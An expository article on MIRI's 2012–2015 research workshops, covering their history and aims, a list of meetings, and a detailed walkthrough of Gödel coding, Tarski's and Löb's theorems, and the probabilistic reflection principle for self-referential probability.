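# The MIRI research workshops of 2013–2015: what they proved, how they worked, and whether AI could replace the participants

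## The workshops and the logic behind them

Between November 2012 and August 2015, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held thirteen workshops on open problems in logic, probability and decision theory (the study of how a rational agent should choose). They lasted from three days to three weeks and had at most thirteen participants each. MIRI expected that people would one day build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that such a machine might rewrite its own program or design its successor. It wanted a mathematical account of how a machine could do that and still keep the goals its builders gave it. Such a machine has to reason about reasoners, including itself, so the mathematics of the workshops starts from results on self-reference that Kurt Gödel, Alfred Tarski and Martin Löb proved between 1931 and 1955.

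### Why an outreach organisation turned to mathematics

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute consisted of one researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for its first four years. It grew from 2004, and by 2006 it put most of its effort into outreach through the annual Singularity Summit conference and a long run of online essays by Yudkowsky. It also taught courses in rational thinking. At the end of 2012 it gave up most of this work. Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the Summit, and a new body, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over the courses. Because the two "Singularity" names were easy to confuse, the sale included a promise to change one of them, and MIRI (2013) announced its present name that January. In a fundraising appeal, *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), the institute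 told donors that twelve years of movement-building had gone well enough for it to "pivot to research". Most of the money from the sale went into a fund for researchers.

The research was on what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values. In its strategy for 2013, published that April, MIRI doubted that more outreach would add much, because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were now doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match (MIRI, 2013). That left a choice between several kinds of research. MIRI divided the open problems of Friendly AI into "math problems", which could already be stated precisely, and "philosophy problems", such as how to extrapolate human values, which were still too confusing for that. It hoped that the philosophy problems would eventually become math problems, as it thought had happened with induction, information and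 rational choice.

MIRI put the mathematics first for two practical reasons. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy, because few people had the background and most of the existing analysis was known to only a handful of people and had not been written down. Mathematical problems were also easier to hand to outsiders. A mathematician with the right training could understand a well-stated problem quickly and might work on it for its own sake, without sharing any of MIRI's beliefs about the future of AI. As evidence, MIRI pointed out that the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had read and commented on a draft result within hours of its being posted online that spring. This shows that such a result could get a professional's attention, but one comment can't show whether professionals would go on to do the work themselves.

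MIRI held workshops instead of simply hiring a few researchers partly because of money. It estimated that a typical small workshop would cost about $5,000, and it said it was short of funds for hiring. At the end of 2013 it had five full-time employees, of whom only Yudkowsky did research. MIRI also borrowed a principle from the literature on lean start-ups, to test guesses cheaply before committing to them. It did not know which of its problems were tractable or who would be good at them, and it would learn more from a series of workshops with different participants than from hiring one or two people. The operations part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* notes that moving to a larger office, two and a half blocks from the Berkeley campus, made hosting easier.

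MIRI gave the workshops, together with its written descriptions of open problems, three aims:

- to identify people it should hire to work full-time on the theory;
- to expose more researchers to the problems;
- to make concrete progress on them.

These aims can conflict. A group that already knows the problem is probably best for proving a theorem in a week, but exposure and recruitment require newcomers. In 2013 MIRI compromised by opening each workshop with a day or two of tutorials. Thirty-five different researchers took part that year. Fifteen had a doctorate, nine of them in mathematics, and three held university posts at assistant professor level or above. The rest were mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Recruitment succeeded soon afterwards, when MIRI hired Benya Fallenstein, who had attended four workshops.

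The mixture of aims also came up in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the record of a discussion that October. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested to Yudkowsky that MIRI had a dual goal of doing useful work and attracting the right community of people. "I guess so," Yudkowsky answered. He added that he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to an AI project that was about to destroy the world thirty years later and thereby making its machines safe. On that view, the theorems were partly a means of finding and training the people who would later have to do the work.

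### The thirteen meetings

The series grew out of a week-long trial in November 2012, when Yudkowsky met with Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, both of Google. According to MIRI's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the institute mainly wanted to test its ideas about team size and see whether the problem was tractable, and thought there was only a small chance of a significant result that week. The four did get one, which they estimated was equivalent to one to three papers. They made this estimate within weeks, before outsiders had seen the work.

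They had found a way for a formal language to contain a probability function for its own sentences, although Tarski's theorem forbids it a truth predicate. They made this discovery at the pilot, but people often date it to 2013, when everything public about it happened. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) records that the draft appeared on March 22 of that year under all four names. Participants in the April workshop improved its central principle. In October Christiano, who had brought the original idea, lectured on it at Harvard, and MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) made a video of the talk available.

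The table follows the list of meetings in MIRI's *Research Workshops*, with participants counted from the names there. Day visitors are left out.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Topic | Main written result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 11–18, 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | Self-trust, approached through probability | *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (draft, 2013) |
| Apr 3–24, 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Several open problems at once | *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* |
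| Jul 8–14, 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Self-trust; probabilities for mathematical statements | Blog post by Abram Demski on a limit to induction in arithmetic |
| Sep 7–13, 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | No finished paper; new toy problems, such as the "Ultimate Newcomb's Problem" |
| Nov 23–29, 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Reflective agents; probabilistic logic | None of its own; the work fed into the December reports |
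| Dec 14–20, 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | Self-trust; logic and probability | Seven short technical reports |
| May 3–11, 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Decision theory; tiling agents | A technical report |
| May 4–6, 2015 | Berkeley | 9 | Decision theory | Online posts |
| May 29–31, 2015 | Berkeley | 11 | Logical uncertainty | Online posts |
| Jun 12–14, 2015 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | Post: *Fixed point theorem in the finite and infinite case* |
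| Jun 26–28, 2015 | Berkeley | 11 | Vingean reflection | Online posts |
| Aug 7–9, 2015 | Berkeley | 11 | Logical uncertainty | Post: *What's logical coherence for anyway?* |
| Aug 28–30, 2015 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory | Post: *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* |

"Tiling agents" are agents that build similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like tiles covering a floor. "Vingean reflection" is reasoning about a more intelligent agent whose exact choices the reasoner cannot predict. "Logical uncertainty" is uncertainty about statements that logic settles but that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The topics of the 2015 meetings all come from Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

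Attendance varied more than the headcounts show. In March 2013, MIRI announced that all twelve participants in the April workshop would stay until April 11, after which the four from the pilot would continue alone. Five people ended up staying for the whole three weeks. For the May 2014 workshop, MIRI invited only people who had attended earlier ones (MIRI 2014). By contrast, the six introductory workshops of 2015 brought together the same four MIRI people (Yudkowsky, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Patrick LaVictoire) and five to seven others who were mostly new. Yudkowsky is the only person listed for all thirteen workshops.

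The written results got shorter as the series went on, from papers to reports to posts, and some of this was deliberate. Results from the earlier workshops had taken a long time to appear even as drafts, so the December 2013 participants set aside time to write theirs up during the meeting and in the days just after it, as Fallenstein explained in *Results from MIRI's December workshop*.

### Sentences as numbers

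Nearly all of this work takes place in or around Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has symbols for zero, "the next number after" (written S, so that S0 is 1), addition, multiplication, equality and the usual logical words. None of these symbols refers to sentences or proofs, but Gödel discovered that numbers can stand for sentences, which lets us turn statements about sentences into statements about numbers.

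A toy code, for example, gives each symbol a number: 1 for "0", 2 for "S", 3 for "=", and so on. The code for a string of symbols is the product of the first primes, one per symbol in order, each raised to the power of its symbol's number. The sentence "0=0" has the symbol numbers 1, 3, 1, so its code is 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. The false sentence "S0=0" has the symbol numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, so its code is 2² × 3¹ × 5³ × 7¹ = 10,500. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so anyone can factor 270 and get "0=0" back.

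Facts about spelling now turn into facts about arithmetic. A string begins with "S" exactly when its code is divisible by 4 and not by 8, as 10,500 is. More complicated properties, such as "is a grammatical sentence", turn into more complicated arithmetic. PA can express any property of strings that a computer could check, and can prove whether each particular string has it. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the code number of a sentence φ. In this code, ⌜0=0⌝ is 270.

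### The diagonal lemma

Once sentences have numbers, a sentence can concern its own number. It isn't obvious that this can be arranged, because writing a sentence's code inside the sentence makes the sentence longer and so changes its code. The diagonal lemma gets round the difficulty. For any property F(x) that the language can express, there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ F(⌜G⌝).

In words, G is equivalent to the claim that G's own code number has the property F.

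The same trick works in English, in a form the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. It puts a phrase after its own quotation: "contains a verb when it follows its own quotation" contains a verb when it follows its own quotation. The sentence describes the result of putting the phrase after its quotation, and that result is the sentence itself, so it refers to itself without a word like "this".

The arithmetical proof works the same way, with a formula's code number in place of its quotation. If n is the code number of a formula A(x) with a blank x, let d(n) be the code number of A(n), the formula with its own code number in the blank. A computer could calculate d, so PA can express it. Now let B(x) be the formula F(d(x)), let b be its code number, and let G be the sentence B(b). By the definition of B, G amounts to F(d(b)). By the definition of d, d(b) is the code number of B(b), which is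 G. So G amounts to F(⌜G⌝).

For a harmless example, let F(x) be "x is even". The lemma gives a sentence equivalent to "my code number is even". In the toy code every string has an even number, since the exponent of 2 is always at least 1, so this sentence is true and PA can prove it. If F(x) is "x is odd", the resulting sentence is false and PA can refute it. Self-reference causes trouble only for some choices of F.

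### Tarski's theorem

Truth is the troublesome property. The sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true and true if it is false. Medieval logicians such as Buridan studied it and its relatives extensively, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox*, and it later played a large part in the growth of modern mathematical logic. Tarski showed that the paradox becomes a theorem for a precise language, so it can't be blamed only on the vagueness of ordinary English.

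Suppose that some formula True(x) of arithmetic held for exactly the code numbers of true sentences. True(270) would hold, because 0=0, and True(10,500) would fail, because 1 is not 0. In general, for every sentence φ,

True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ.

Apply the diagonal lemma to the property "not True(x)". It gives a sentence G, the liar, with

G ↔ not True(⌜G⌝).

But the assumption about True, applied to G, gives True(⌜G⌝) ↔ G. Together, these make G equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible, so no such formula exists. Adding a new symbol "True" to the language does not help, because the diagonal lemma also applies to formulas containing that symbol, and the same argument works. A consistent language rich enough for arithmetic therefore cannot contain a predicate that holds of exactly its own true sentences.

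The liar sentence needs its negation to produce a contradiction. Without it, the sentence is "I am true", which can consistently be called either true or false. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, an online guide to the pilot's result, left out the negation, and a reader pointed out the omission.

In the draft that MIRI released, the four participants in the pilot described two standard ways of responding to Tarski's theorem. The more popular is to talk about the truth of one language only in a second, richer language, whose truth is discussed in a third, and so on. The other is to let some sentences, including the liar, be neither true nor false. The participants objected that languages of this second kind have no predicate for testing whether a sentence is undefined and no bound on how many sentences are undefined, so a reasoner thinking about itself finds many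 ordinary statements undefined along with the paradoxical ones. The objection has some force for a machine that has to reason about its own beliefs in its own language. A hierarchy of languages is also awkward for such a machine, because it cannot define truth for whichever level it is working at.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

PA can express provability, unlike truth. A proof in PA is a finite list of formulas, each either an axiom or derived from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, and a computer can check whether a given list qualifies. Lists of formulas can have code numbers, as single formulas do. So PA can express "p is the code of a proof of the sentence with code x", and therefore also "there is a proof of φ", which logicians abbreviate as □φ. For instance, □(0=0) is true, and PA can prove it using the code of a short proof of 0=0.

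The provability predicate obeys three rules, which have names from modal logic:

- Necessitation: if PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. (A proof exists, and PA can check it.)
- Distribution: PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). (Given proofs of "if φ then ψ" and of φ, one joins them to get a proof of ψ.)
- Introspection: PA proves □φ → □□φ. (This is necessitation again, carried out inside PA.)

The rules do not include □φ → φ, "if φ has a proof, then φ", though a newcomer would expect it. Everyone who trusts PA believes every instance of this rule, but PA can prove an instance only when it can already prove φ. This is Löb's theorem, published in 1955.

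The proof starts from the diagonal lemma, applied to the property "if x has a proof, then S". That gives a sentence L with

L ↔ (□L → S).

Suppose now that PA proves □S → S. Then PA also proves each of these lines:

1. L → (□L → S), which is one half of the equivalence just given.
2. □(L → (□L → S)), by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → S), by distribution.
4. □L → (□□L → □S), by distribution again.
5. □L → □□L, by introspection.
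6. □L → □S, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → S, from line 6 and the supposition that □S → S.
8. L, because line 7 is exactly what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, by necessitation from line 8.
10. S, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition is used only at line 7, and the other lines are routine steps about proofs. PA can formalize this whole argument about itself, so it also proves □(□S → S) → □S.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether PA can prove it. By Löb's theorem, PA can show in advance that any PA proof of the conjecture would be reliable, by proving "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", only if it can prove the conjecture itself. When S is the false statement 0=1, □(0=1) → 0=1 amounts to "PA does not prove 0=1", which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, it would also prove 0=1. So if PA is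 consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's theorem restricts what PA can prove, but it also shows that some self-referential sentences are provable. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. This is the counterpart for proof of "I am true", but while "I am true" could be either true or false, H is provable. PA proves □H → H, as half of the equivalence, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H. The same argument applies to any sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own provability.

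### Truth, trust and cooperation

A reasoner cannot have an exact truth predicate for its own language, so participants in the pilot workshop asked whether it could have something nearly as good, such as an assignment of probabilities to sentences that is also right about its own probabilities. A related problem, how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved, took up much of the July, November and December 2013 workshops and returned in 2015.

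The problem of trust between agents comes from Löb's theorem. A machine that acts only on what it can prove needs a proof that its successor's conclusions are reliable before it switches the successor on. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if the successor uses the same proof system. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this difficulty by its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

The third question was about cooperation, and the theorem helps with it. Suppose two programs play a game in which each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each program can read the other's code and cooperates if it can prove that the other will. They seem stuck, each waiting forever for the other to commit. Their situation has the same circular form as Henkin's sentence.

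## How probability gets round Tarski's theorem

Tarski's theorem is about a predicate with two values, true and false. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a March 2013 draft, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász replaced this predicate with a function that can take any value from 0 to 1. They proved that a language can contain a symbol for its own probability function, and that the function can describe its own values to any precision short of exactness. In the excerpt that MIRI published with the draft, they argued that this loses very little, because in practice we already have to treat most meaningful assertions as more or less probable.

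### Coherent distributions

The construction starts from a language L and a theory T, a set of axioms in L. T could be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It must be strong enough to code sentences as numbers and to express statements about fractions. We then add one new symbol, P, to L and call the larger language L′. The axioms of T don't mention P, so they allow P to be any function.

ℙ is a function, defined outside the language L′, that assigns a probability ℙ(φ) to each sentence φ of L′. P is a symbol within L′, so P(⌜φ⌝) can appear in sentences such as "P(⌜0=0⌝) > 1/2". ℙ assigns probabilities to these sentences too. So far, nothing makes P refer to ℙ.

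ℙ is a coherent distribution if all its values lie between 0 and 1 and it obeys these rules:

- Tautologies have probability 1 and contradictions have probability 0.
- ℙ(φ) = ℙ(φ and ψ) + ℙ(φ and not ψ), for any φ and ψ.
- Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability.

We also want ℙ to give probability 1 to every axiom of T. The draft omitted the rule about equivalent sentences. Readers of the *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* noticed this when they couldn't prove that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ".

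A distribution ℙ that follows these rules gives a way to build a theory at random. The procedure goes through a list of all the sentences of L′. At each sentence that the theory has not yet settled, it adds the sentence with the probability that ℙ gives it, conditional on everything already added, and otherwise adds its negation. The finished theory is consistent and settles every sentence, and the probability that it contains φ is exactly ℙ(φ). A coherent distribution is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over complete consistent theories, each of which describes one way the mathematical world might be.

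Every theory that ℙ ranges over contains all the consequences of T, so ℙ gives probability 1 to each theorem of T, however long its shortest proof. If ZFC proves Goldbach's conjecture, every coherent distribution over ZFC gives the conjecture probability 1, even if nobody has found the proof. No real reasoner could match this. ℙ leaves uncertainty only about sentences that T can neither prove nor refute, which include almost all sentences about P.

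### Why exact self-knowledge fails

A coherent ℙ can be completely wrong about itself. It might give some sentence φ probability 1 and also give probability 0 to "P(⌜φ⌝) = 1". To make P a name for ℙ, the natural demand is that for every sentence φ of L′ and all fractions a and b,

a < ℙ(φ) < b if and only if ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

In words, φ's probability lies between a and b exactly when ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. No coherent distribution can satisfy this rule. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G that is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1", a probabilistic version of the liar sentence. By the rule, ℙ(G) < 1 if and only if ℙ assigns probability 1 to "P(⌜G⌝) < 1". Because G is equivalent to that statement, ℙ assigns it probability 1 if and only if ℙ(G) = 1. So ℙ(G) would be less than 1 if and only if it equaled 1, which is a contradiction.

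The draft kept only one direction of the rule:

if a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

This is the reflection principle. It gives one direction of what we wanted, and most of the other direction follows from it. Suppose ℙ(φ) lies outside the closed interval [a, b]. Then ℙ(φ) is either below a or above b, and by reflection ℙ gives probability 1 to the corresponding statement, "P(⌜φ⌝) < a" or "P(⌜φ⌝) > b". So ℙ gives probability 0 to "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b". Therefore, if ℙ gives "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" positive probability, then a ≤ ℙ(φ) ≤ b.

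The principle avoids the liar paradox because its inequalities are strict. If ℙ(φ) is 0.3, reflection requires ℙ to assign probability 1 to ℙ(φ) lying between 0.29 and 0.31, between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and so on. It does not require ℙ to assign probability 1 to ℙ(φ) being exactly 0.3, or at least 0.3, because every open interval that contains 0.3 also contains numbers above and below it.

### A sentence with probability 0.3

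Let G now be the sentence "this sentence has probability below 0.3", or more precisely

G ↔ P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3.

Suppose ℙ(G) were less than 0.3. By reflection, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3, and therefore to G, which contradicts the assumption. Suppose instead that ℙ(G) were more than 0.3. Then ℙ would assign probability 1 to P(⌜G⌝) > 0.3, and therefore probability 0 to G, which is again a contradiction. So ℙ(G) must be exactly 0.3.

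There is no contradiction if ℙ assigns G probability 0.3. Since G is equivalent to "P(⌜G⌝) < 0.3", that statement also has probability 0.3, and its negation, "P(⌜G⌝) ≥ 0.3", has probability 0.7. ℙ assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and the same holds for any other positive margin around 0.3.

No ordinary number is below 0.3 and also above 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999 and so on forever. But the theories in the lottery only have to be consistent. A contradiction would need a finite proof, which could use only finitely many of these conditions, and any finite number of them can hold together. So there are consistent theories in which P(⌜G⌝) is infinitesimally below 0.3. In this example they carry 30 percent of the weight.

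The infinitesimals cause a problem, which is easiest to see in the liar with threshold 1. The same reasoning gives this liar probability exactly 1. ℙ therefore also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the liar's probability is below 1, which is false. For each particular natural number n, ℙ also assigns probability 1 to the claim that the liar's probability is above 1 − 1/n. But ZFC proves that any number below 1 is at or below 1 − 1/n for some n. So ℙ assigns probability 1 to the claim that the liar's probability is at or below 1 − 1/n for some n, and also to the denial of this for each particular n. Logicians call such a set of claims ω-inconsistent. It contains no contradiction, but its claims cannot all be true of the ordinary natural numbers.

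The truth-teller, a probabilistic version of Henkin's sentence, behaves differently. An example is the sentence H defined by H ↔ P(⌜H⌝) > 0.3. If ℙ(H) is above 0.3, reflection implies that it is 1, and if it is below 0.3, reflection implies that it is 0. It can also be exactly 0.3. Reflection therefore allows the truth-teller three possible probabilities but the liar only one, whereas Löb's theorem shows that Henkin's original sentence is provable. In August 2014 a reader of the draft tried to prove a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, to analyse such truth-tellers.

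### The existence proof

The example shows what a reflective distribution must do with one sentence. The proof has to show that some distribution satisfies the principle for every sentence of L′ at once, including sentences that refer to each other in complicated ways. It treats this as a fixed-point problem.

Think of a distribution as a point in a space with one coordinate for each sentence, where the coordinate for φ is the number ℙ(φ). There are infinitely many coordinates, each between 0 and 1. Let A be the set of points that are coherent and give probability 1 to T. This set has several useful properties:

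- It is not empty. Any complete consistent theory that contains T gives a point in A, with 1 for the sentences in the theory and 0 for the rest.
- It is convex, which means that the average of two points in A is also in A. Mixing two lotteries gives another lottery.
- It is compact. By a theorem of Tychonoff, the whole space of points with coordinates between 0 and 1 is compact. A is closed within it, since each coherence rule is an equation between a few coordinates and stays true in the limit.

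The next step is to define a map f that takes each distribution ℙ′ in A to the set of distributions that describe ℙ′ correctly. A distribution ℙ belongs to f(ℙ′) if it assigns probability 1 to the sentence "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" for every sentence φ and every open interval (a, b) that contains ℙ′(φ). In other words, ℙ assigns probability 1 to the symbol P standing for ℙ′, up to infinitesimals, though ℙ itself need not resemble ℙ′. If some ℙ belongs to f(ℙ), then ℙ describes itself correctly, which is the reflection principle.

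The set f(ℙ′) is never empty. Take a model of T whose numbers include the values of ℙ′, and let the symbol P stand for ℙ′ in that model. The axioms of T are still true there, because they never mention P. Let ℙ assign 1 to every sentence true in this model and 0 to every other sentence. This ℙ is coherent and describes ℙ′ correctly.

The set f(ℙ′) is also convex, because if two distributions both assign probability 1 to everything on the list, so does their average. But the set of reflective distributions is not convex. One reflective distribution gives the truth-teller H probability 0 and another gives it 1, but their average gives it 0.5, which violates reflection. The proof therefore can't find a reflective distribution by averaging.

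The last condition is that f has a closed graph. This means that if distributions ℙ′₁, ℙ′₂, … tend to ℙ′, distributions ℙ₁, ℙ₂, … tend to ℙ, and each ℙₙ describes ℙ′ₙ correctly, then ℙ describes ℙ′ correctly. Suppose a < ℙ′(φ) < b. Because the interval is open, ℙ′ₙ(φ) also lies inside it from some n on, so ℙₙ gives probability 1 to "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b" from then on, and therefore the limit ℙ does too. The argument would fail with closed intervals, because a sequence can tend to a point in a closed interval that contains none of its terms. For example, 0.29, 0.299, 0.2999, … tends to 0.3, which is in the interval [0.3, 1], but every term is below 0.3.

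Kakutani's fixed-point theorem applies to a map that sends each point of a compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset of that set. If the map has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own image. Kakutani proved this for finitely many dimensions, and Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended it to spaces like this one. So some distribution ℙ belongs to f(ℙ), and it is coherent and reflective.

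We can graph the part of the map that concerns the sentence G with threshold 0.3, with ℙ′(G) on the horizontal axis and the possible values of ℙ(G) on the vertical axis. To the left of 0.3, a distribution that describes ℙ′ correctly assigns G probability 1, so the graph is a horizontal line at height 1. To the right, it is a horizontal line at height 0. At 0.3 itself, ℙ(G) can take any value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two pieces and crosses the diagonal at (0.3, 0.3). If we required exact self-knowledge, the vertical line would disappear and the graph would jump from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal, so there would be no fixed point.

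The draft concluded that Tarski's result depends, in a sense, on requiring complete certainty, without even an infinitesimal error. But its theorem is weaker than the word "definability" in the title suggests. The theorem adds P as a new symbol and shows that a suitable interpretation exists, but it does not define P by a formula of L. Even probability 1 does not serve as a truth predicate, as the liar sentence with threshold 1 shows.

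### Computing the distribution, and trusting it

A fixed-point theorem of this kind gives no procedure for finding the point. That is a serious gap in an account of how a machine could reason, and part of it is impossible to close. Suppose a program could compute a coherent ℙ to any desired precision. For each sentence φ, we could run the program until it had ruled out either 0 or 1 as the value of ℙ(φ). Theorems of T have probability 1 and sentences that T refutes have probability 0, so this would sort all sentences into two piles, with every theorem in one and every refutable sentence in the other. No program can do this for a theory that contains enough arithmetic.

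*A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, a post on joint work with Sam Eisenstat, gives a distribution that a program could compute if it had a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. Equivalently, an ordinary program could keep revising its estimates of the probabilities so that they eventually settle, though it could never detect when they had. The distribution satisfies reflection for the formula that defines it, without an extra symbol P.

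Dropping the symbol creates a new difficulty. The existence proof needed T to leave P unconstrained, but T might well prove things about a specific program that rule out the behaviour a correct description requires. To prevent this, the program first searches for a proof in T that it will not produce some particular finite set of values. If it finds one, it produces exactly those values. T could then prove that the program had done so, and would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, there is no such proof, and the program goes on to compute a reflective distribution with the oracle's help. The method works by ensuring that T can prove very little about the distribution. A commenter thought this limitation didn't matter much, since the distribution could gain information about itself by conditioning on observations instead.

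A second limit concerns self-trust. A distribution that satisfies the reflection principle can't be certain that it does, because the draft already showed that certainty would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* rules out even a small positive probability for the statement that P is coherent and satisfies reflection. The proof can use G, the liar sentence with threshold 1. The argument above proves that if P is coherent and reflective, then P(⌜G⌝) = 1, which means that G is false. So ℙ must consider "G is false" at least as probable as "P is coherent and reflective". But ℙ is itself reflective, so it gives G probability 1 and "G is false" probability 0. It must therefore give "P is coherent and reflective" probability 0 as well.

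The post grew out of an attempt to build a system that would gain self-trust by repeatedly updating on its own reflection principle. The plan fails because a system can only update on a statement that already has positive probability, and the reflection principle does not. In December 2015 another post weakened the principle to require only that a distribution's expectations of its own expectations be correct. It offered a proof, not yet vetted, that a distribution can be certain it satisfies this weaker principle, which allows errors of any size as long as they cancel out on average.

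### Is the principle too weak?

When Yudkowsky announced the draft on LessWrong, Abram Demski objected to the one-way arrow. Philosophers who study truth often split Tarski's condition into two halves, one going from a sentence to the claim that it is true and the other going back. Many theories of truth keep only the first half, which risks making too many sentences count as true. Demski thought the reflection principle had this problem. As far as he could see, a distribution might satisfy it trivially by giving probability 1 to every statement of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", whether or not the statement was true.

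Christiano replied that coherence rules this out, because a coherent distribution can't be certain both that φ's probability is below 0.3 and that it is above 0.3. He also pointed out a converse that follows from the principle. If ℙ gives "a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b" positive probability, then that statement is true. He admitted that having "<" in one direction and "≤" in the other was unsatisfying, but he thought the limitation modest, since he never relied on exact comparisons between floating-point numbers when he wrote code.

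Demski then suggested a neater rule: if ℙ is certain of a statement of the form "a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b", that statement is true. Christiano answered that the true value might equal a or b exactly, and Demski agreed. Both came to describe the system as having slightly too many strict inequalities and slightly too few non-strict ones, with the two errors fitting together. This answers the charge of triviality, but the computer scientist Gary Drescher found a more damaging case concerning how much an agent can do with the principle.

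Drescher gave an agent a choice between two actions. Let G be the sentence "this sentence has probability below 0.1", so that a reflective distribution must give it probability 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. Action B yields 5. Since G has a 0.9 probability of being false, A yields 9 on average, so the agent should choose it. But Drescher found that the agent could choose B and have a coherent, reflective distribution that supports that choice.

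The fault lies in how the agent judges an action it won't take. It calculates the probability of G given that it chooses A by dividing the probability of "G and I choose A" by the probability of "I choose A". If the agent chooses B, and its distribution gives this probability 1, both of those probabilities are 0. Reflection allows the symbol P to give them any infinitesimal values, so their ratio can be, for example, 0.99. A then seems to be worth only 0.1, so the agent prefers B, and its certainty that it would choose B turns out to be correct.

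Drescher concluded that coherence and reflection don't single out a distribution that such an agent could safely use, and noted that nobody had claimed they did. Fallenstein had run into similar problems and doubted that a stronger reflection principle would solve them. Even if the distribution also had to be accurate on the assumption that the agent chose A, A would still look worse than B on that assumption, and an agent that picks the best action would not have chosen A. Fallenstein suggested trying an agent that works out the payoff of each action directly instead of assuming that it has taken the action.

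### The improved principle and the set theory

Participants in the April 2013 workshop improved the reflection principle, but the improvement seems never to have been written up separately. The 2015 posts on computing and trusting the distribution still start from the March draft's strict inequalities. One of them mentions in passing a stronger theorem, that some reflective distribution also assigns probability 1 to its own coherence, but adds that the proof had not been published.

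When MIRI (2013) announced the April workshop, it said the same method also gave a probabilistic set theory with unrestricted comprehension, the rule that every property defines a set. Ordinary set theory excludes this rule because it leads to Russell's paradox: the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly when it isn't. In a probabilistic theory, this set could be a member of itself with probability 1/2. MIRI thought the theory would be strong enough for ordinary mathematics, unlike earlier attempts with fuzzy sets, which had proved incompatible with mathematical induction. MIRI promised a paper, but none seems to have appeared. Yudkowsky had warned in March that the set theory was at an even earlier stage than the rest of the work and might easily not work out.

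### Later work on self-referential probability

Philosophers working on the same problem have made different compromises. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts from a minimal set of laws for a probability predicate that can apply to sentences about itself. It shows that we can't consistently add even the modest principle that any sentence with probability 1 also has probability 1 of having probability 1. The contradiction again comes from the liar with threshold 1. The proof depends on a rule that assigns probability 1 to the theory's own principles, so it leaves open whether the added principle could hold without being assigned probability 1. That would resemble the situation of a reflective ℙ, which can satisfy its reflection principle but cannot assign it probability 1.

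In *How to express self-referential probability*, Catrin Campbell-Moore kept more self-knowledge but gave up some of the laws of probability. She adapted a method that Saul Kripke introduced for truth in 1975. Kripke's construction starts with no sentence about truth settled and settles more in stages, until a further stage changes nothing. Some sentences, including the liar, are never settled. In Campbell-Moore's version, such sentences may have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the range is 0 to 1 for a sentence that the construction leaves entirely open. The classical law that "φ or not φ" always has probability 1 therefore fails for the liar, whereas Christiano's distribution obeys it.

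In return, Campbell-Moore can keep a principle of introspection, that an agent is certain of its own probabilities. The obvious formulation of this principle leads to contradiction. She argued that the formulation is at fault because it uses the probability predicate to turn quoted sentences back into assertions. The principle becomes consistent if a separate truth predicate is used for that instead. Her approach accepts undefined sentences, despite an objection to them in the 2013 draft.

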